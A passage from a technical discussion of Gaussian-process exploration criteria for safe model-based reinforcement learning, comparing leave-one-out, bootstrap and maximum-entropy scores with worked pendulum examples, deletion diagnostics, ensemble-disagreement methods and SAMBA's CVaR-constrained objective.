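Cowen-Rivers and colleagues write that the score measures how much a reading at the candidate would add, on average, to what the learner knows about the *training* outputs, which are the readings it already has. In support, they argue that each term is zero exactly when the candidate and the training output have no covariance, given the rest of the data. That shows when the score is zero, but it doesn't show that a positive score measures learning.

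Mutual information allows a more direct test. The mutual information between the function value at the candidate and reading $i$, given all the other readings, is the drop in entropy at the candidate when reading $i$ arrives:

$$I_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\frac{\sigma_{-i}^2}{\sigma^2} = \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+r_i).$$

Because mutual information is symmetric, the same number also measures how much knowing the value at the candidate would reduce uncertainty about reading $i$, given only the other readings.

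To compare it with the score, average the KL divergence over the readings that the other data made plausible. The average of $z_i^2$ is then 1, and the divergence becomes

$$r_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1+r_i) = e^{2I_i} - 1 - I_i.$$

This always increases with $I_i$ and nearly equals $I_i$ when $I_i$ is small. So for a single training output, the interpretation gives the correct ranking of candidates, at least on average over possible readings.

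The expression grows exponentially when the mutual information is large. A mutual information of 0.1 contributes 0.12 to the score before averaging, and a mutual information of 1 contributes 5.4. With several training outputs, a candidate that depends strongly on one reading can therefore score higher than one that depends moderately on several, even if its average mutual information is lower. Suppose one candidate has a mutual information of 1 with one reading and 0 with another, while a second candidate has 0.6 with both. The second has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.5, but the first has the higher score, 2.7 against 1.7.

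The exponential growth comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. In the reverse order, from the full prediction to the reduced one, the average is exactly $I_i$. The reverse order also limits the score at an isolated measurement, giving 1.9 instead of 60 for the single reading at 15 degrees.

A more basic difficulty with the interpretation is that the learner still has reading $i$. If measurements are exact, a new one gives no further information about the old ones, yet the mutual information and the score are still positive. If measurements are noisy, a new one can improve the estimate of the true function value behind an old reading, but often not by much. In the example with readings at 10 and 15 degrees, learning the exact torque at 5 degrees would cut the variance of a forgotten 10-degree reading by 44 per cent, but with that reading in the data, it would cut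 the variance of the true value at 10 degrees by about 1 per cent.

The criterion therefore measures how much the current prediction relies on individual past readings. This is related to how informative a query could be, but there is no particular reason to maximise it when the goal is to get the most information from the next measurement. Krause and colleagues' mutual-information rule, by contrast, concerns places that have no sensor yet.

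### Cook's distance and other deletion diagnostics

Statisticians have long removed data points one at a time to find out which of them drive a result. Cook (1977), in *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression*, introduced a measure of how much each data point contributes to the fitted coefficients. Cook's distance combines the size of the point's residual with the variances of the residual and of the prediction:

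$$D_i = \frac{t_i^2}{p}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of coefficients, $t_i$ is the residual divided by its standard error, and $h_i$ is the leverage, the weight of a data point in its own fitted value. A point with a large distance either has high leverage, often because it lies far from the rest, or doesn't fit the pattern of the others. The analyst can check it for mistakes or collect more data around it.

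The leave-one-out criterion contains the same expression. If the candidate is the input of measurement $i$, $r_i$ equals $h_i/(1-h_i)$ and $z_i$ replaces $t_i$. The term $r_i z_i^2$ is then Cook's distance multiplied by $p$, except that Cook's version estimates the noise variance from the data. The remaining terms account for the confidence lost by removing a measurement, which Cook's distance doesn't count separately.

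KL divergence has also been used in this setting before. *A Predictive View of the Detection and Characterization of Influential Observations* (1983) applied it to linear regression. *Assessing the predictive influence of cases in a state space process* (Cavanaugh and Johnson, 1999) studied time series with a hidden state that has to be inferred. Its diagnostic is the KL divergence between the distribution of the hidden states based on all the data and the distribution after some of the data are removed. *A Diagnostic for Assessing the Influence of Cases on the Prediction* (2001) does the same for the predicted values of missing observations, which is very close to predicting at an unmeasured input.

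These diagnostics measure the effect of deleting a fixed data point, whereas the acquisition function fixes a candidate and averages over the deleted points. The larger difference is in purpose, because statisticians treat a result that depends heavily on one data point as a warning, while a learner using the leave-one-out criterion chooses the candidate whose prediction depends most on individual data points.

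### Leave-one-out errors in computer experiments

Researchers use leave-one-out calculations more aggressively when designing computer experiments. They want to approximate a slow simulation with a fast model, using as few runs as possible. Because a run can't damage anything, they can deliberately sample where the model is likely to be wrong. They predict the result of each completed run from the others and place new runs near those they predicted badly.

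Ginsbourger and Schärer fitted a GP to ten evenly spaced points on a curve that varies much more in some places than in others. The GP's standard deviation was about the same across the range, although the true errors were concentrated in the left half. The leave-one-out errors were larger in the left half too, but they were also large at the right-hand end, where the prediction was good.

False alarms like this are to be expected because the leave-one-out error measures sensitivity to lost information rather than accuracy, as *Adaptive surrogate models for parametric studies* (2019) points out, citing Cressie. The paper also reports that sampling by this error alone can produce clusters of points.

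*Cross-validation based adaptive sampling for Gaussian process models* (Mohammadi, Challenor and colleagues, 2020) develops a method that tries to deal with both problems. It begins with an example where the plain leave-one-out error is misleading. Nine runs lie along a steep S-shaped curve, with the fifth at its midpoint. Without the fifth run, the GP still predicts the midpoint correctly by symmetry, so the error is zero in the steepest part of the curve. The method therefore adds the variance of the leave-one-out prediction to the squared error. This total is largest at the ends of the range, where more runs help little, so the method divides it by the standard deviation of the squared error.

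In the notation above, the result is

$$\frac{1+z_i^2}{\sqrt{2+4z_i^2}}.$$

The division leaves only the standardised residual. The expression is never zero, but it is smallest when the residual is zero, so the midpoint run in the paper's example gets the lowest possible value.

These values exist only at completed runs. To extend them to the whole input space, Mohammadi and colleagues fit a second GP to their logarithms. They then look for the input with the highest expected improvement, a standard score from optimisation that rewards both a high predicted value and uncertainty about it. Because expected improvement tends to pile new runs on top of the worst one so far, they multiply it by a repulsion factor,

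$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-\mathrm{corr}(x,x_i)\right],$$

where the correlation comes from the second GP. The factor is zero at every completed run and approaches one far from all of them, so an input in unexplored territory can still win. The leave-one-out criterion gives the same input a score near zero. Imaginary runs at the corners and along the faces of the input space also enter the repulsion factor, which discourages the method from spending real runs on the edges.

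Mohammadi and colleagues tested the method on four mathematical functions and two engineering formulas. For a problem with $d$ inputs, each test began with $3d$ runs and ended with $30d$. They repeated it from ten different starting designs and took the median prediction error over 3,000 test points. The competitors were:

- maximum variance, which ranks single inputs as the maximum-entropy criterion does
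- EIGF, which adds the posterior variance to the squared difference between the prediction and the nearest completed run
- MICE, a method based on mutual information
- a Latin hypercube, which spreads all the runs evenly in advance

| Problem | Inputs | Most accurate method | Leave-one-out method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Franke | 2 | Latin hypercube | Close to the hypercube after about $25d$ runs |
| Hartman | 3 | Latin hypercube | Better than maximum variance and EIGF |
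| Friedman | 5 | EIGF | Error fell steadily |
| Gramacy and Lee | 6 | Latin hypercube | Better than maximum variance and EIGF |
| Electronic circuit | 6 | EIGF | Performed well |
| Piston | 7 | Leave-one-out | Most accurate |

The leave-one-out method was the most accurate on only one problem, but it was more consistent than its rivals. EIGF was the most accurate on two, but it stopped improving after about $10d$ runs on the piston problem and was the least accurate method on the Gramacy and Lee function. The Latin hypercube and maximum variance both did badly on the two engineering problems. The Latin hypercube also requires the experimenter to fix the number of runs beforehand, whereas the adaptive methods can stop once the model is accurate enough. Mohammadi and colleagues advise against maximum variance for more than five inputs.

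Choosing four runs at a time worked about as well as choosing one at a time, and it saves time when several computers are available. *Cross-Validation Based Adaptive Sampling for Multi-Level Gaussian Process Models* (2023) later extended the method to multi-level models.

It is unclear how much of the performance is due to the leave-one-out error. Mohammadi and colleagues say further work is needed to separate its contribution from that of the repulsion factor, and they have not proved that the error eventually goes to zero.

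## What does the bootstrap criterion measure, and how does it differ from ensemble disagreement?

Where readings are crowded, removing one of them barely changes a prediction. The bootstrap criterion makes a much larger cut. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues split the data at random into two halves, fit a GP to each half, and measure how far apart the two predictions are at the candidate input. They repeat this for several random splits and take the average:

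$$\zeta_{\text{boot}}(x_*) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}\big(p(x_* \mid D_b),\; p(x_* \mid D'_b)\big).$$

$D_b$ and $D'_b$ are the two halves in split $b$. The designer chooses the number of splits, $B$. (The paper's list of experimental settings gives no value for it.)

The symmetric divergence $\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}}$ is the average of the KL divergences in the two directions. For two normal distributions the logarithms cancel, which leaves

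$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{sym}} = \frac{1}{4}\left[(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_1^2}+\frac{1}{\sigma_2^2}\right) + \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_2^2}+\frac{\sigma_2^2}{\sigma_1^2}-2\right].$$

A gap between the means counts heavily if either half has a low variance. The other terms depend only on the ratio of the variances and add up to zero when the variances are equal.

The clamped pendulum has two readings, 0.4 at 10 degrees and 0.5 at 15 degrees, so the only possible split puts one reading in each half.

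| Angle | Mean and variance from the 10° reading | Mean and variance from the 15° reading | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10° | 0.396, 0.010 | 0.300, 0.636 | 15.8 |
| 12.5° | 0.350, 0.229 | 0.437, 0.229 | 0.017 |
| 15° | 0.240, 0.636 | 0.495, 0.010 | 17.2 |
| 20° | 0.054, 0.982 | 0.300, 0.636 | 0.087 |
| 25° | 0.004, 1.000 | 0.067, 0.982 | 0.0021 |
| 30° | 0.000, 1.000 | 0.005, 1.000 | 0.000014 |

The score is high at the two readings because one half is almost certain there and the other isn't. Midway between them, the score is lower than at 20 degrees because the two halves are equally uncertain and their readings are similar. A candidate can therefore have data on both sides and still score low.

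### Two misleading names

The statistical bootstrap draws a new data set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, so some points appear several times and others not at all. In a large data set, each draw contains about 63 per cent of the original points, and two draws share about 40 per cent of them. The halves in the bootstrap criterion share no points, so their predictions differ more, because no single reading influences both.

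The other name, Jensen–Shannon divergence, appears only in the 2022 paper. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' preprint gives the same formula without it. If $M$ is an equal mixture of the two predictions, the real Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

The true Jensen-Shannon divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or about 0.69, whereas the symmetric KL divergence has no upper limit. A learner that used the true Jensen-Shannon divergence would score 15 degrees at no more than 0.69 instead of 17.2. It would also need numerical integration, because a mixture of two normal distributions isn't normal.

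### Why the score vanishes far from the data

As with leave-one-out, the readings affect the predictions less as the candidate moves away from them. The predictions from both halves therefore return to the same prior, and the divergence between them falls to zero.

Far from the data, the score is close to half the squared gap between the means, divided by the signal variance. At 25 degrees the gap is 0.063, so this approximation gives 0.0020, while the exact score is 0.0021. The gap shrinks in proportion to the kernel values, so the score falls in proportion to their square.

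In Cowen-Rivers and colleagues' experiments, the GPs predict the change in the state from one time step to the next. Far from the data, the GPs for both halves revert to the same prediction of that change, whatever the system would do there.

The two halves must share their kernel settings for this to work. If refitting the settings to each half gives signal variances of 1 and 2, the halves return to different priors far from the data, and the score levels off there at 0.125.

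### Comparison with leave-one-out

Removing half the data usually changes a prediction more than removing one reading, and the difference is greatest where readings are dense. Suppose there are ten readings at 15 degrees, so that each half has five and a posterior variance there of about 0.002. If the readings scatter as the noise variance implies, the squared gap between the two means averages about 0.004, and the score is about 1. With a hundred readings, the variances and the squared gap are ten times smaller, so the score is still about 1, whereas the leave-one-out score would fall from 0.06 to 0.005. The bootstrap criterion is therefore closer to the stated aim of favouring dense data, although its score does not rise with density.

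The bootstrap criterion still scores isolated readings too highly. Suppose eleven readings are at 15 degrees and one is at 25 degrees, in the forbidden band. In every split, one half has no reading near 25 degrees, so the bootstrap score is at least 24 there, compared with about 1 at 15 degrees. The leave-one-out score is at least 3.9 at 25 degrees and about 0.05 at 15 degrees. The gap is proportionally smaller under the bootstrap criterion, but a learner that follows either score returns to the band.

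The bootstrap score also depends on which splits the learner draws. With 30 readings there are about 78 million ways to halve the data, and different splits can give very different scores. Suppose two of twelve readings are at 25 degrees and the other ten are at 15. A split that separates the pair gives a score of around 1 at 25 degrees, while one that keeps them together gives at least 48. The probability that a split keeps them together is 5 in 11. If the learner averages only five splits, there is about a 5 per cent chance that all five separate the pair, and the score will then be less than a twentieth of the average over all splits. Leave-one-out doesn't vary in this way, because it covers every possible deletion.

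*Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* (2013) similarly warns that small sets of bootstrapped models will probably make learning more random, which may matter most at the beginning, when skewed data can easily mislead the learner.

More splits reduce the variation but take more computation. Fitting two GPs to $n/2$ readings each takes about $2(n/2)^3 = n^3/4$ operations, so four splits take about as many operations as one fit to all the data.

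### Query by committee

Comparing models to decide where to measure is an older idea. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) credits query by committee to Seung and colleagues in 1992. The learner trains several models on the labelled data and requests a label where they disagree most. This is meant to shrink the version space, the set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. If two models predict different labels, the new label will contradict at least one of them.

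For regression, *Pool-Based Sequential Active Learning for Regression* (2018) describes a method by RayChaudhuri and Hamey. The method draws several bootstrap copies of the data, duplicates included, fits a model to each, and selects the candidate where the models' predictions have the largest variance. *Active Learning for Regression by Inverse Distance Weighting* (2022) mentions a variant in which each model is fitted with a different part of the data left out. With two models, each would be fitted to a different half of the data, which is the same as one split in the bootstrap criterion.

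People normally use a committee of models to find inputs where predictions are uncertain. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) says that high disagreement marks inputs that are ambiguous or under-represented in the training data. But the bootstrap criterion gives under-represented inputs a score near zero if they are far enough from the training data.

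A GP committee can behave in the usual way if its members are sampled from the posterior, as *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* describes for probabilistic models. Each member would then be a random function consistent with the data. The squared gap between two such functions at $x_*$ averages $2\sigma^2(x_*)$, so this committee ranks candidates by posterior variance, as the maximum-entropy criterion does. After one reading at 15 degrees, the average squared gap is 0.02 there and 2 at 30 degrees.

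### Disagreement among neural networks

Away from the data, each bootstrapped neural network continues the pattern it learned in training, so the networks usually don't return to a common prediction. For example, the output of a network with rectified linear units becomes a straight line far enough out in any direction. If two networks agree at 15 degrees but continue with slopes of 0.02 and 0.03 per degree, the gap between them is 0.1 at 25 degrees and 0.3 at 45 degrees. Under the GP, the gap between the two halves shrinks over the same distance.

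Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, built an exploration method on this kind of disagreement, with query by committee as the model. They train five networks to predict the next state, give each a different random initialisation and its own bootstrap sample, and reward the learner with the variance of their predictions,

$$r(x,u) = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J}\big\|f_j(x,u)-\bar f(x,u)\big\|^2,$$

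where $J$ is the number of networks and $\bar f$ is their average prediction. In well-explored states, all the networks have enough data to learn the same answer. In unexplored states they are all likely to be wrong, and Pathak and colleagues expect them to be wrong in different ways.

The reward also differs from the bootstrap criterion where data are plentiful. The networks' disagreement fades there, even if the outcome is random, because they all learn the average outcome. Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits, where a 0 always led to another 0 and a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases, whereas a reward based on prediction error stayed high for the random one. The bootstrap criterion stays near 1 in well-measured places because it divides the squared gap by variances that shrink just as fast.

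The researchers also tested the method on a real robot arm with three objects on a table in front of it. After 700 practice actions rewarded only by disagreement, the arm touched objects it had never seen before in about 67 per cent of its test actions, compared with 17 per cent for a random policy and 1 per cent for a policy trained on prediction error. The prediction-error policy also used a slower training method, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. Each policy was tested on only 80 actions, but the lead over random actions is too large to be chance. The researchers wanted the arm to touch objects in this experiment, but the same reward would also have sent it towards fragile ones.

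### When networks agree in unvisited states

The networks in an ensemble don't always disagree in unfamiliar states. *Model-Based Active Exploration* (2018) introduced MAX, which rewards divergence between an ensemble's predictions of the next state. With a simulated four-legged robot, it explored more of a U-shaped maze than methods that reward novelty only after encountering it. But when *Implicit Generative Modeling for Efficient Exploration* (2019) ran MAX in such a maze, the networks' predictions grew similar after about 2,000 steps, and exploration slowed before the robot had explored the whole maze. In *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020), MAX beat the paper's own method with 16 or more networks but lost to it with small ensembles. The two later papers each proposed a rival method, which could bias their comparisons against MAX, though the result with large ensembles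 favours it.

Ensemble members can also disagree for reasons that have little to do with missing data. *Active Learning for Regression by Inverse Distance Weighting* points out that two networks may disagree simply because one of them got stuck at a poor solution during training.

### Separating the prior from the resampling

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018), in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, argue that resampling alone can't create uncertainty that isn't in the data. If a learner has only seen rewards of zero, every bootstrap sample contains only zeros, and the networks may all learn to predict zero everywhere. They would then agree in unvisited states, much as two GP halves do. *Bootstrapped model learning and error correction for planning with uncertainty* (2020) notes that random initialisation partly makes up for this by acting as a kind of prior.

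Osband and colleagues' remedy is to give each network its own random function, fixed before training, and to train the network so that the sum of the two fits the data. For a GP, the corresponding construction is

$$f_j(x_*) = g_j(x_*) + k_*^\top (K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}\big(Y+\varepsilon_j-g_j(X)\big).$$

Here $g_j$ is a random function drawn from the GP's prior, $g_j(X)$ is the column of its values at the training inputs, and $\varepsilon_j$ is fresh noise with the same variance as the measurement noise. The result is an exact sample from the posterior. Far from the data, $k_*$ goes to zero and only $g_j(x_*)$ remains. Each member has a different $g_j$, so the members disagree most where there are no data.

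Osband and colleagues tested what random prior functions add while keeping the resampling the same. Each network trained on a random selection of about half the data, similar to the half-splitting in the bootstrap criterion, except that the selections could overlap. The task was a grid of up to 60 rows in which the learner moved left or right at each step. It earned the reward only by moving right every time, and each move right carried a small penalty. All the bootstrap versions beat random exploration, but only the one with random prior functions could still learn the largest grids. On a second task, swinging up a pole attached to a cart, that version was the only method to earn any positive reward. These networks predicted future reward, and the learner followed one network at a time instead of seeking disagreement, so the results are indirect evidence about acquisition functions.

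Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation*, analysed the same ingredients in linear regression. Without random priors or noise added to the data, every member of the ensemble finds the same solution, so the members never disagree. Random priors make them disagree even without resampling. Adding noise to the measured values as well lets a large ensemble match the exact posterior. In their classification experiments with neural networks, an ensemble with only random initialisation did better than a single model, and adding random priors and bootstrapping improved it further. They found that bootstrapping helped most when the signal-to-noise ratio varied between inputs.

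The bootstrap criterion's caution therefore comes from the GP prior that both halves share, not from the resampling. Replacing the GPs with neural networks while keeping the random halves may produce a score that rises in exactly the states where the original falls to zero.

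## How do the three criteria rank the same points?

Far from the data, the maximum-entropy score is at its highest and the other two are close to zero. The worked example below, which is new and not taken from the cited papers, compares the three scores at shorter distances.

The Gaussian process has one input, $x$, measured in length-scales, so one unit would be 5 degrees on the clamped pendulum. The signal variance is 1 and the noise variance is 0.01. The two readings are 0 at $x=0$ and 0.5 at $x=1$.

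### Two readings

The kernel value between the two inputs is $e^{-1/2}=0.607$. The noisy kernel matrix and its inverse are

$$K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I=\begin{bmatrix}1.01&0.607\\0.607&1.01\end{bmatrix},\qquad A=\begin{bmatrix}1.549&-0.930\\-0.930&1.549\end{bmatrix}.$$

For the candidate $x=2$, the kernel values with the two readings are 0.135 and 0.607. Multiplying them by $A$ gives the weights −0.354 and 0.813. The posterior mean is 0.813 × 0.5 = 0.407 and the posterior variance is 0.555, so the entropy is 1.12.

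The leave-one-out and bootstrap scores also need the predictions from each reading alone.

| Prediction at $x=2$ | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| From both readings | 0.407 | 0.555 |
| From the reading at 0 | 0 | 0.982 |
| From the reading at 1 | 0.300 | 0.636 |

The leave-one-out criterion compares each one-reading prediction with the prediction from both readings. The KL divergences are 0.249 and 0.015, which average 0.13. The bootstrap criterion compares the two one-reading predictions with each other, which gives 0.11. Because there are only two readings, both criteria use the same pair of one-reading models.

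The same steps at other inputs give:

| $x$ | Entropy | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.89 | 17.1 | 17.9 |
| 0.5 | −0.24 | 2.42 | 0.42 |
| 1 | −0.89 | 21.0 | 21.8 |
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 1.16 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |

The leave-one-out criterion ranks these inputs in the opposite order to entropy, except that entropy ties the two measured inputs. The bootstrap criterion gives nearly the same order as leave-one-out, but puts $x=1.5$ above $x=0.5$. As on the pendulum, the bootstrap score is low at the midpoint because the two one-reading predictions are equally uncertain there. The leave-one-out score stays high there because both predictions are much wider than the full prediction.

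Of these six inputs, a learner using the maximum-entropy criterion would choose $x=4$. With either the leave-one-out or the bootstrap criterion, it would measure again at $x=1$. Both of these criteria score $x=1$ higher than $x=0$ because the reading at $x=1$, 0.5, is further from the value predicted from the other reading.

Repeating the measurement at $x=1$ would give only 0.34 nats of information about the function, compared with 2.31 for a measurement at $x=4$. It would also reveal little about whether the model is right. De Boi and Van Soom (2026) point out in *What Can a Gaussian Process Design Test?* that the difference between two readings at the same input tests only the assumed noise, whatever the kernel.

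A new reading near old ones can be more useful than one would expect from its low variance. De Boi and Van Soom looked for the measurement most likely to reveal a narrow bump missing from the model. The best place to measure was at the bump, where the variance was small, rather than at the boundary, where it was largest. In their simulations, choosing the next input this way raised the probability of detecting a local error from 0.48 to 0.72, while choosing it by variance raised it only to 0.51. But the experimenter has to specify the suspected error in advance, and neither the leave-one-out nor the bootstrap score includes that information.

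If the learner repeats the measurement at $x=1$ and gets 0.5 again, the leave-one-out score there drops from 21.0 to 0.10. The highest score is then at $x=0$, the other input the learner has measured.

### A third reading

Suppose instead that the experimenter measures at $x=0.5$ and gets 0.273, the value the model predicted. The posterior variance there falls from 0.036 to 0.008, and the entropy falls from −0.24 to −1.00. The entropy at $x=4$ stays at 1.42, so the entropy gap between the two inputs grows from 1.66 to 2.42.

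The leave-one-out score falls at all six inputs. At $x=0$ it drops from 17.1 to 1.6, and at $x=0.5$ from 2.42 to 0.36. The only change in the ranking is that $x=0.5$ is now just below $x=1.5$, which scores 0.38.

With three readings, each split puts one reading on one side and two on the other. Averaged over the three possible splits, the bootstrap score at $x=0.5$ rises from 0.42 to 4.8. In every split, one side now has a reading at $x=0.5$. In two of the three, the other side has only a single reading half a length-scale away, so it is much less certain there. A new measurement can therefore make the same point more attractive under the bootstrap criterion while making it less attractive under another.

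### Twenty safe readings and one unsafe one

Cowen-Rivers and colleagues expect both of their scores to be highest near dense data, which they assume are safe. We can test this with 20 safe readings spaced evenly between $x=0$ and $x=1$, and a single unsafe reading at $x=10$ that represents one accidental visit to the forbidden region.

Ten length-scales away, the cluster has no influence. Without the unsafe reading, the prediction at $x=10$ is the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. With it, the variance is 0.0099, about a hundredth as large. Removing that reading therefore gives a KL divergence of at least

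$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(100-\log 101\right)=47.7,$$

and removing any of the other 20 changes nothing there. Dividing by 21 gives a leave-one-out score of at least 2.3. For the bootstrap criterion, one part of each split contains the unsafe reading and the other doesn't, so the score is at least 24.8.

| Location | Entropy | Leave-one-out | Bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the safe cluster | −2.00 | about 0.03 | about 1 |
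| End of the safe cluster | −1.42 | about 0.03 | about 1 |
| The unsafe reading, $x=10$ | −0.89 | at least 2.3 | at least 24.8 |
| Unvisited, $x=5$ | 1.42 | close to 0 | close to 0 |

(The leave-one-out and bootstrap figures for the cluster are averages over readings that the model considers plausible.)

Under both criteria, the learner returns to the unsafe input, as in the smaller pendulum examples. The scores at $x=10$ assume an unsafe reading of exactly zero, which gives the lowest possible values. If the reading were 1, a typical size under this prior, the leave-one-out score would be 4.6 and the bootstrap score 49.8. Even with a reading of zero, every input within about half a length-scale of $x=10$ has a higher leave-one-out score than any input in the cluster.

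Adding more safe data doesn't help. With 200 safe readings, the leave-one-out score at the unsafe input falls to 0.24, but the score in the cluster falls to about 0.0025, so their ratio is no smaller than before. The bootstrap scores hardly change.

The maximum-entropy criterion ranks the unsafe input above the cluster but far below any unvisited input, so it is unlikely to send the learner back to the unsafe input.

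### Why an isolated reading matters so much

An isolated reading has high leverage, meaning a large weight in its own fitted value. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes leverage as a measure of whether an input is an outlier among the other inputs. *Bayesian measures of leverage and influence* (2025) notes that readings with high leverage may also be influential, meaning that deleting them changes the fit. The leave-one-out criterion is higher where deleting a reading changes the fit more, so it favours inputs where the data are sparse but not absent.

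As an example, De Boi and Van Soom fit a plane to readings at the four corners and the centre of a square. Each corner has a leverage of 0.7 and the centre 0.2. If the centre reading is wrong, 80 per cent of the squared error appears in the residuals. For a corner reading, only 30 per cent does, because the plane can tilt to fit the bad reading.

For a GP, De Boi and Van Soom use the matrix

$$S=\sigma_\varepsilon^2\,(K+\sigma_\varepsilon^2 I)^{-1}.$$

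If reading $i$ is off by one unit, the gap between the reading and the GP's fit at that input changes by $S_{ii}$. In the example with the safe cluster, $S_{ii}$ is between about 0.65 and 0.9 for the safe readings and 0.01 for the unsafe one. If a sensor failed during the unsafe visit, the GP's fit there would almost match the faulty value, and the error couldn't be detected from the other readings.

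### Repeated unsafe visits

The two criteria differ sharply when there is more than one unsafe reading. The next table has the same 20 safe readings and one, two or four readings at $x=10$, assuming that the true value there is zero and that the readings scatter around it with the noise variance.

| Unsafe readings | Leave-one-out at $x=10$ | Bootstrap at $x=10$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 24 |
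| 4 | 0.03 | 10.5 |

After a second reading, the leave-one-out criterion gives almost no extra weight to $x=10$. Statisticians call this effect masking. Several outliers can hide one another when the analyst checks them one at a time, which De Boi and Van Soom describe as a familiar difficulty in outlier detection.

The bootstrap score hardly falls with two unsafe readings, because 10 in 21 splits put both on the same side and give a divergence of about 50. With four, only about 9 per cent of splits put them all on the same side, but the divergence in those splits is about 100, so the average is still ten times the score in the cluster.

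The difference matters for a moving system, because a single pass through the forbidden band usually leaves several readings close together. The leave-one-out criterion would then score the band only slightly higher than the safe data, while the bootstrap criterion could still score it much higher. This may be one reason why Cowen-Rivers and colleagues found that leave-one-out explored better, although they don't test that explanation. If a fast pass left only one reading in the band, both criteria would have the problem again.

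### What the example leaves out

Real dynamics models have more than one input, and readings are further apart when there are more inputs. If the readings lie at random in a box three length-scales wide in every direction, the average squared distance between two of them is 1.5 times the number of inputs. At that distance the kernel value is 0.47 with one input but only 0.01 with six. With six inputs, a modest data set would consist mostly of isolated readings, both safe and unsafe. Each would have a high leave-one-out score, so an unsafe reading would stand out less clearly than the one at $x=10$ does.

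The example also keeps the kernel settings fixed. *Regression*, a textbook chapter on Gaussian processes, shows how much a refit can change them. It makes predictions from one data set with three length-scales. The settings with a length-scale of 1 are those that generated the data. For length-scales of 0.3 and 3, the signal and noise levels are those that best explain the data. The following table applies each set of settings to an isolated reading of zero and gives the KL divergence from removing that reading, before averaging over the data set.

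| Length-scale | Signal standard deviation | Noise standard deviation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.08 | 0.00005 | over 200 million |
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 1.16 | 0.89 | 0.35 |

The settings in the middle row had clearly the highest likelihood. With few data, the choice can be less clear. The learner would favour an isolated reading very strongly if the fit attributed almost none of the variation to noise, and hardly at all if it attributed most of the variation to noise.

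Finally, the example scores single inputs, whereas a moving system collects a score at every step of a path. Suppose the learner can either stay in the safe cluster for 30 steps, scoring 0.03 each time, or travel to the unsafe input and reach it ten steps later. With a discount factor of 0.95, which Cowen-Rivers and colleagues use for one of their systems, staying gives a total of 0.47. Travelling to the unsafe input gives 1.4, even if every other step of that path scores zero. A separate safety constraint could still rule that path out, but the leave-one-out score alone would rank it higher.

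## What did the direct comparison find?

SAMBA (safe model-based and active reinforcement learning) combines the leave-one-out score with a safety constraint. Reinforcement learning finds a good policy by trial and error. Cowen-Rivers and colleagues first mapped the three criteria over the states of simulated systems, then trained policies on five tasks, with and without the leave-one-out score.

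### How SAMBA learns

SAMBA builds on PILCO, an earlier method that fits a GP to a system's dynamics and improves the policy inside that model. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy in the real system and add the results to the data. The first policy is random.
2. Refit the GP, which predicts how the state changes from one time step to the next.
3. Simulate rollouts of the policy by drawing each new state at random from the GP's prediction.
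4. Adjust the policy to do better on the simulated rollouts, and go back to step 3 many times before returning to the real system.

The policy therefore trains mostly in simulation. The pendulum learner starts with 30 real samples and finishes with about 1,600, whereas a single epoch of policy training uses 30,000 simulated steps.

The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Training makes an action more likely if the rest of the rollout goes better than expected. The expectations come from two other networks, called critics, one for the task cost and one for the leave-one-out score.

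The policy has to solve

$$\min_\pi\; 0.9\,\mathbb{E}[C(\tau)] - 0.1\,\mathbb{E}[\zeta(\tau)] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(L(\tau)) \le \xi.$$

Here $\tau$ is a simulated rollout, $C(\tau)$ is its task cost, and $\zeta(\tau)$ is the sum of its leave-one-out scores. $L(\tau)$ is its safety cost, and $\xi$ is the designer's limit on it. $C(\tau)$, $\zeta(\tau)$ and $L(\tau)$ are all discounted. The minus sign turns the leave-one-out score into a reward.

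Cowen-Rivers and colleagues chose the weight of 0.9 because it gave reasonable results in all their experiments. The balance between task cost and exploration also depends on the sizes of the two totals. With these weights, a task cost of 5 and a leave-one-out total of 45 would count equally. On the clamped pendulum, the leave-one-out score ranged from about 0.05 at crowded readings to 60 at an isolated one, so the exploration term could be anything from negligible to dominant.

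### A limit on the worst rollouts

Many safe-learning methods limit the average safety cost, which can be low even when rare outcomes are disastrous. SAMBA therefore limits the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average cost in the worst $1-\alpha$ fraction of outcomes, where $\alpha$ is the risk level.

Suppose a policy has ten equally likely rollouts. Eight have a safety cost of 0, one has a cost of 1 and one has a cost of 5. The average cost is 0.6. At $\alpha = 0.8$, CVaR is the average cost of the worst two rollouts, which is 3. The policy would meet a limit of 1 on the average cost but exceed the same limit on CVaR.

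The formal definition is

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min_\nu\left[\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(Z-\nu,\,0)\big]\right].$$

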